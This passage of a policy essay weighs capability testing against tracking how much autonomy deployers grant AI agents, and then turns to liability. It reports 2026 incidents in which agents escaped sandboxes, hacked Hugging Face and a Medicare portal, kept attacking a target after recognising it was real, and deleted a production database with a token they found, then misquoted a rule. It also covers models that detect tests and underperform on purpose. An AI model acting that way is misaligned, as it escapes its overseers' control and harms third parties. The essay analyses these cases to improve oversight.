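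Anthropic makes a related argument against rules that require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants regulators to focus instead on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents and would bear some of the cost of strict approval rules. The conclusion could still be right, as the example of the hotel's manager shows.

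The best reply to gaming is to measure what the review catches. An auditor could slip 20 faulty invoices into the hotel's queue over three months, some with the wrong amount and some that the hotel had already paid. If the manager stops 18 of them, her true detection rate is probably between about 68% and 99%. If she stops none, it is probably below 17%. Twenty invoices are too few for a precise estimate, but they are easily enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who presses "approve all". (The auditor would need to intercept the planted payments before any money moved.)

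Planted errors can be gamed too, if staff learn to recognise them or if the company plants easy ones. An outside auditor should choose them and keep changing them. The auditor should also compare the results with real mistakes found later, since a reviewer may reliably catch duplicate invoices but often miss a supplier's forged bank details.

Deployers could also avoid measurement by moving their riskiest agents to a service that keeps no logs, or to an open-weight model on their own machines. Rules that apply only to developers of the largest models would give them more reason to do so. Records from tool providers are the best protection, because the hotel's bank processes the payment whichever model requested it. But to count payments by agents, the bank would need to distinguish them from payments by people, using either reliable identifiers or a way to detect agents that don't use them.

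## When capability still determines the risk

An assessor can't learn anything about an undeployed model from the permissions deployers grant. Those permissions are also only the limits people set, and a capable enough agent may get past them. Both are reasons to measure capability, and three incidents from 2026 help show how strong those reasons are.

### What only capability tests can provide

Testers can measure a model's capabilities before release, when there are no customer permissions or logs to examine. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that specify when to test, such as during training and before and after deployment, and that aim to draw out a model's full capabilities to avoid underestimating them.

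In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because preliminary results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including limits on network and tool access. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Logs of how people used older models would have given the company no reason to restrict Astra.

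Capability results can also give early warning that deployers may grant a model more autonomy. Deployers tend to loosen control after a model has performed well, and their logs show the change only once it has happened. If a new model can complete week-long jobs in tests, an assessor has some time to ask which deployers will want to stop checking such jobs and what could go wrong if they do.

When somebody steals a model, or its developer publishes the weights, there may be no deployer willing to answer questions. Whoever runs the model chooses its permissions, and the developer can't recall the copies. An assessor has to assume that somebody will give the model every tool and no supervision, and capability tests are the main evidence of what would happen then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many outside models, including open-source ones, will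 soon match the capabilities that OpenAI's agents showed in that incident.

Capability also limits what a careless deployer can unleash. Let *D*(*c*, *g*) be the worst damage that a model with capability *c* can do when a deployer grants it access and authority *g*. Granting more never makes the worst case better, so

$$D(c, g) \le D(c, g_{\max})$$

where *g*<sub>max</sub> means every tool and no supervision. If testers give a model all of that and show that it can't do something dangerous, they have ruled out the danger for every deployer at once, including those they have never heard of. No survey of permissions can achieve this.

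In practice, testers may set the bound too low. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their discoveries and computing power, which OpenAI says made them far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this.

The bound also helps only while the model couldn't do serious damage even with full access. Once it could, an assessor needs to know how much access it actually has. The bound never ruled out some kinds of damage. For example, any agent that can run a delete command can wipe a database if it has the password.

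### Three cases of agents exceeding their limits

Records of granted autonomy would be of little use if capable agents took more autonomy than their deployers granted. The three 2026 incidents are the best available test of whether this happens, although they all involved developers' own agents rather than customers'.

In July, OpenAI had several models attempt difficult hacking exercises in isolated test environments. It authorised them to attack the practice targets, but not to use the internet or contact agents on other tasks. The agents got onto the internet, communicated with one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. Willison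 (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked.

An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The evidence for these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research but limited it to events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

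The Medicare incident happened in June, before the Hugging Face breach, but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine online. When an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its access to some information, the agent got in anyway and read non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

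Nobody appears to have noticed the breach at the time. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI first recorded the incident internally on or before 12 August, during a review of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, and the agency's staff found the email the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

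Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had authorised its agents to break into fictional targets in a simulation and had told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment. In six test runs, the agents gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases date from April. Anthropic found the incidents in late July by searching 141,006 past runs, after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

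### Would an indicator have given warning?

In two of the three cases, a list of permissions would have been falsely reassuring. For both the July tests at OpenAI and the Anthropic case, the list would have shown isolated agents with no internet access. The Anthropic list would have been wrong from the start.

The list would have shown that the Medicare agent had live internet access without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public models. That deserves attention, but OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one in a thousand had similar access, a warning based on access alone would have flagged millions of runs.

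Records of the autonomy the agents actually exercised would have given better warning. The OpenAI team saw the unauthorised activity about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since run the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

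OpenAI built that system after studying the incident, so it already knew what the monitoring had to catch. An incident in September is more convincing. When a different model reached the internet during training, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Capability tests would have given only a general warning. OpenAI was running the July exercises to find out how well its models could hack, so it already had reason to think they might be good at it. It didn't know whether its isolation was strong enough to contain them.

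The other two cases needed less capability. Anthropic's models used basic methods, and the Australian portal was outdated enough that the government now plans to replace it. How capable an agent must be to cause trouble depends on the weakest system it has access to. A capability threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which is based on well-protected targets, could therefore be too high to catch incidents like these.

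### Is a failed barrier a deployment choice?

Someone who favours tracking deployment can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were the deployers here, and that faulty containment was one of their choices. Both companies ran the tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

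OpenAI also gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An assessor who asked about supervision and task choice as well as permissions would have found several reasons to worry.

The reply works well for Anthropic's incidents. The connection was open by mistake, and a tester could have found it without knowing anything about the model. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, though, and the model's behaviour also mattered. In all four runs involving one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. In a different test, a newer research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

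The reply is weaker in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had closed the connection, and its agents used previously unknown flaws to get around this. The same isolation might have been adequate for a weaker model, so whether it was a sound choice depended partly on the model's capability. If every escape counts as proof that the deployer chose badly, the claim that deployment determines the risk can never be wrong, and it can't help anyone in advance. An assessor has to know what the model can do against containment to say beforehand that it is too weak.

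OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their limits and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This testing shows how a particular model performs against a particular set of limits, information that neither a general capability score nor a permission list contains.

Such a test needs many attempts to show that escapes are rare, because a few hundred without an escape can't rule out an escape rate of about 1%. At that rate, 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed, would produce about 1,400 escapes. Tests of today's models also don't show whether a more capable model, or a larger group of models, would escape.

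### How practice changes without a new model

Capability tests can't detect a change in the settings people use, such as the switch to auto mode as Claude Code's default. Suppose a product has 500,000 users, and 20% of them have switched off approval for each action. If the vendor makes this the default and 90% of the other users keep it, the number working without those approvals rises from 100,000 to 460,000 in one update, while every capability score stays the same. This is one way deployment overhang could turn into exercised autonomy.

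Other changes are more gradual. The marketing professor Stefano Puntoni told The Indian Express that people may learn to delegate more as products they already use, such as Microsoft Office, gain automation features. These users might never decide to adopt an agent, so a survey about adopting agents could miss them.

Deployers can also tighten their practices quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November policy, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop models' output in research work within 35 seconds of a command. Nobody can retrain a model that fast, so deployment is worth watching even where capability determines the risk.

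### What the EU Code and company frameworks count

The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to consider both capability and autonomy. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CSET explains that they must consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities, and that affordances include the degree of human oversight. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as another example. Developers then work out how each risk could arise and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

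This use of "affordances" is broader than that of Stix and colleagues, who would class an approval requirement as a permission. A bigger problem is that a developer has to make its first assessment before it knows how customers will supervise the model. It could write one scenario in which people approve every consequential action and another in which nobody does. It could then use logs from its earlier models to estimate how common each will be.

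OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability to determine when safeguards are required. A model that reaches the High level needs them before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical rating by what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore assumes access, which is close to testing the model at *g*<sub>max</sub>.

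The levels cover only some dangers. When OpenAI last revised the framework, it still treated long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which it was developing threat models and tests, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). These are more closely related to loss of control than the categories with thresholds, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

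OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian requirements, does cover loss of control. Blockport's second-hand summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, says OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. A new connection to a payment system could therefore prompt a review even if the model were unchanged.

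OpenAI's November policy goes furthest in combining the two. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each new stage. At every stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are strong enough for the model's "capabilities and access". During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using a model, it can reach more of the internet and more internal systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

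Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds mainly by capability, but they give some weight to how AI is used. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for instance, drew partly on the company's survey of how staff used the model. One Google DeepMind threshold is met when AI has already substantially accelerated AI development, so it depends on what people have done with AI as well as what it can do. Stix and colleagues write that Google DeepMind has committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system "undermine human control".

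### A rule that uses both

An assessor could rate each deployment on both capability and delegation. Capability is high if the model could cause serious harm if given every tool and no supervision, or could get past the limits placed on it. Delegation is broad if the system can make serious changes that are hard to reverse and nobody would check them in time.

| | Narrow delegation | Broad delegation |
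|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Carry out ordinary checks | Cut permissions or restore review |
| High capability | Test the limits using the model itself, and monitor it in real time | Don't run it until delegation is narrow |

Capability testing alone underestimates the risk in the top-right cell, where a weaker model acts with little oversight. For example, if a clinic lets an old, mediocre model update prescriptions unchecked, a simple mistake could kill a patient even though the model's test scores are unremarkable. Tracking delegation alone underestimates the risk in the bottom-left cell, where a powerful model is restricted by limits that it may be able to break. OpenAI's July tests nominally fit this description.

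A rating can go out of date, so the rule also needs triggers:

1. If a deployer switches to a new model, or lets the old one use much more computing power per task, assess capability again.
2. If someone plans to add a tool, widen a permission or change a default setting, assess delegation again before the change takes effect.
3. If an agent goes beyond its limits, even harmlessly, rate its capability as high and pause the work until somebody can explain what happened.
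4. If nobody has tested a limit, rate delegation as though the limit did not exist.
5. If tests can't show that a model's capability is limited, for example because it solves nearly all of them, rate it as high.

The rule still requires judgment about what counts as serious harm, but it doesn't depend on a universal capability threshold for loss of control, which researchers have been unable to agree on. Testers can learn a lot about a particular deployment by having the model try to get past the limits.

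Good behaviour in tests should not be enough to move a model out of the "high capability" row. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only in that test. It might also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which is another reason for the fifth trigger.

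At OpenAI, the third trigger would have applied in late May, and pausing the affected work then might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But the people who saw the warning would still have had to pass it to someone with the authority to stop the runs. A company that adopts the rule should therefore name that person in advance.

The fourth trigger would have caught Anthropic's problem. Nobody had verified that the test machines were offline, so the rule would have put the tests in the bottom-right cell until somebody checked. Only about one run in 23,500 led to an incident, so checking every run by hand would have been excessive, but testing the connection once for each environment would have taken little effort.

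If OpenAI had rated the Medicare agent's capability as high, the agent would have belonged in the bottom-right cell from the start, because it had live internet access and apparently nobody was checking its actions as it worked. OpenAI would then have had to restrict an agent whose task was to look up public statistics, which would have seemed excessive in June. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train its frontier models without live internet access.

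## Does tracking deployers let developers off?

A rule that rates each deployment by how much it delegates gives most of the work to deployers, who have to cut permissions, restore review and test limits. Critics could object that it asks too little of developers.

The objection is that officials tend to regulate what they can count. If they count how often a hospital's staff skip approvals, they will write rules for hospitals, and after an accident they will first investigate the person who pressed "approve". But the developer decides how capable the model is, what its default settings are and what its advertising promises. If a developer turns approvals off by default, its customers' figures get worse immediately. A regulator who saw only those figures would blame thousands of deployers for carelessness and miss the developer's decision that caused the change.

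### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over in an emergency, especially after the automation has been flying for hours. But the certificate covers only the software, so if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

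Approval records for agents could have the same effect. If an agent asks to run a script without showing its contents and a person agrees, the log will record the approval. If the script then wipes a disk, the log will make it look as though the person was negligent and the product had proper safeguards.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been looking at her phone, so she was not purely a scapegoat, but she had no say in how the braking was set up.

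In another case, the blame went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians had no way of knowing. Investigators had already traced the fault when the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. This suggests good records can protect the nearest person from blame if they show what that person could see and control. Elish chose a handful of accidents and studied public blame rather than legal liability, so her cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

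### Making the deploying organisation answer

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio took the opposite view in October 2026. He told Help Net Security that "the vendor is never the answer" and that an organisation that switches on an agent is responsible for what the agent does. Within the organisation, he would hold the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly people can stop it. He pointed out that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

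There are good reasons for this. The deployer chose the task, benefits from it, knows what a mistake would cost and could have decided not to use an agent. An injured customer can also find the deployer more easily than the company that trained the model. And because Nandakumara would hold a senior manager responsible, his proposal needn't turn the employee who clicks "approve" into a crumple zone. It could do that to the manager, though, if the manager has no real power to stop the agent. (Illumio sells security products to deployers, so it benefits when they feel responsible.)

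### Models or uses

Both positions belong to an older dispute about whether the law should regulate AI models or the ways people use them. In 2024 the two sides fought over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while their fellow researcher Andrew Ng opposed it. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

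In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that focuses on models. According to Reason (2025), it would require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, which would let people sue developers for harm their systems cause. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

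Ng's motor analogy fits agents less well than it fits older software. Unlike a motor, an agent can find a password in a file and connect itself to a new system, so its own behaviour partly determines how it is used. But Ng is right that the same component can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

Tracking delegation focuses more on how AI is used than on how it is built, although many of its indicators, such as default settings and the wording of approval prompts, describe what a vendor built. Critics also predict that regulation will follow measurement. So far, that pattern has favoured deployers, since researchers have measured models far more than deployments, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York put their reporting duties on developers. Better data on deployers could correct this imbalance before creating one that favours developers.

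### What courts and contracts have settled

Nandakumara says that courts and regulators have been consistent, and that is true on one point, a deployer's responsibility to its customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice that its chatbot had given about a bereavement discount. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* reports that the tribunal rejected what amounted to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But the tribunal didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier, and a deployer that is fully responsible to its customer can still have a claim against its supplier.

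In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, which would have shifted the blame for errors to them, but the court rejected that argument. Google was both developer and deployer, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility between two companies.

Two American rulings contradict the claim that the vendor can never be held responsible. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue claims against a company that supplied AI hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employer's agent. Neither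 ruling is a final finding of liability.

The law is less settled for AI systems that act than for those that only produce text. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open". On 5 August, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents broke the federal anti-hacking law by accessing customers' accounts on the customers' behalf. When an agent breaks in without anyone asking it to, the same law requires proof of intent, and The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that no court has yet decided how to establish it.

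Negligence claims don't require proof of intent. A plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and each recorded incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Better tracking could therefore increase a developer's liability. Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test some of these theories. The non-profit LASST has sued under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida also wants to stop OpenAI advertising ChatGPT as safe, so its suit covers marketing, which tracking deployers' permission settings would not capture.

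Contracts support the objection better than the court decisions do. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. No regulator's indicator caused that change, so developers can shift responsibility whether or not anybody tracks deployers. Some lawmakers want to keep developers liable. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability for hacking. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", apparently aimed at one-sided contracts.

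### How the EU divides the duties

The EU AI Act regulates both models and uses. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on a rented model and sells it to a bank, the model's developer, the software company and the bank each have their own duties.

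The recruitment tool counts as high-risk. Once the postponed rules apply, the software company will have to manage the tool's risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under Article 14, the company must also design the tool so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The bank must follow the instructions as well as carry out its oversight and logging duties. This partly answers Elish's concern, because if a recruiter at the bank approves unfair rejections because the tool gave her no way to spot them, the software company may have broken the law too.

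Article 25 explains when a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
2. It substantially modifies the system.
3. It changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes it high-risk.

A bank that used a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants would meet the third condition. The provider's duties for that system would pass from the assistant's maker to the bank. The maker would still have to give the bank information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. The maker could therefore avoid this remaining duty by adding one sentence to its terms, which is the kind of escape the objection is about.

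The developer of the underlying model keeps its own duties whatever the bank does. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing instructions or connecting tools doesn't count.

Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for the loss of data used professionally. A company whose agent deletes its business database would depend mainly on its contracts to recover its losses.

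### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it hit a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds and also made the recent backups unavailable. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings were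 missing. Railway later recovered the data.

Four companies contributed to this:

- PocketOS left a token with full account access where the agent could read it. Crane says he created the token to manage web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could delete volumes.
- Railway let programs delete a volume at once, although people who did the same thing on its dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but "the path of least resistance" produced one with more access than the work required.
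- Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, according to Crane, and they didn't stop this one.
- Anthropic's model guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. It later quoted a rule against destructive commands that it said it had broken, although the quoted rule mentions only git, a tool for managing versions of code. A model's explanation after the fact is also weak evidence of why it acted.

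Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. PocketOS deserves more of the blame if it had switched approvals off, and Cursor deserves more if its product ran the command without asking by default. A record of granted autonomy would show which happened, so it could count against either company.

How responsibility divides depends on the rule:

| Rule | Who pays | What they would have reason to do | Who would have less reason to change |
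|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | PocketOS | Restrict tokens, keep separate backups, approve deletions | Railway, Cursor and Anthropic |
| Developer only | Anthropic | Train models to ask before deleting, or limit what customers may connect | PocketOS, Railway and Cursor |
| Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply | Probably Railway | Make deletions reversible for programs as well as people | Whoever had only costlier precautions |

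The first two rules don't cover Railway, which neither trained the model nor deployed the agent. So dividing all responsibility between developers and deployers is too crude for this case.

Some invented numbers show why the third rule points to the host. Suppose a host has 20,000 customers who use agents, and each year one in 1,000 loses a database worth $50,000. The expected loss is

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$50{,}000 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

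If every customer bought a separate backup for $100 a year, together they would spend $2 million to prevent 90% of the loss, or $900,000. A 48-hour undo window would cost the host $40,000 a year and prevent 95% of the loss, or $950,000.

Under the deployer-only rule, each customer faces an expected loss of $50 a year and won't pay $100 for backups that would prevent most of it. The host doesn't pay for the losses, so it has little reason to add the undo window unless customers know to ask for one. All 20 deletions could then happen every year, even if everyone acts sensibly given the costs they face. If backups cost $20, customers would have reason to buy them, but the undo window would still cost a tenth as much overall.

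Railway's response suggests that its fix took little effort too. One week after the deletion, Railway (2026) announced that volume deletions by programs now have the 48-hour window. Its spokeswoman still described the cause as a "rogue customer AI", according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). Blaming the customer's agent made little sense when Railway could fix the fault in a week.

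The third rule gives different answers in other cases. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable" and began automatically separating development and production databases. Replit was well placed to prevent the deletion because it ran both the agent and the platform. In March 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Claude Code. He blamed himself for letting the agent run commands that could destroy his infrastructure, then added deletion protection and daily backup tests. He had real control over those commands, so he isn't a good example of a moral crumple zone.

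An undo window can't recall an email that has already gone out, so the easiest precaution there may be an approval step in the agent product. If a model can get past ordinary limits, its developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm.

The rule would also be hard to apply, because courts would have to compare precautions that nobody took, and every party would argue that somebody else's was cheaper. Nor can it deter a company from causing damage far beyond what it could pay. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that panellists at an October 2026 event discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on a US law for nuclear accidents.

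### Recording who chose each setting

Measuring a cause of harm doesn't settle who is liable for it. Traffic authorities count how many drivers wear seat belts, but carmakers still have to fit the belts. Anthropic's February study concludes that the autonomy agents exercise is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Because Anthropic supplies both the model and the product for Claude Code, data on how people use it also reflect Anthropic's choices. Data on AI companies' in-house agents likewise reflect those companies' choices.

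The objection is still a good reason to change what assessors record. A count of skipped approvals alone would leave out the product's design. For each permission, assessors should record the default, who changed it and when, and what the user saw before agreeing. They could then attribute the change to the vendor if its new default removed approvals for 360,000 users, or to the hotel if a manager there switched approvals off despite a clear warning.

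Assessors should also compare how much autonomy deployers grant with different products. If 70% of one product's customers let agents delete files unchecked, and only 15% of a rival's similar customers do, the product is a likely cause of the difference. That would be enough to justify asking the vendor about its design, though it wouldn't be proof, since less cautious customers may prefer the first product.

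If a developer released figures on its customers' habits without the history of its own default settings, it would give the one-sided picture the objection warns about. Regulators should therefore ask for both together.
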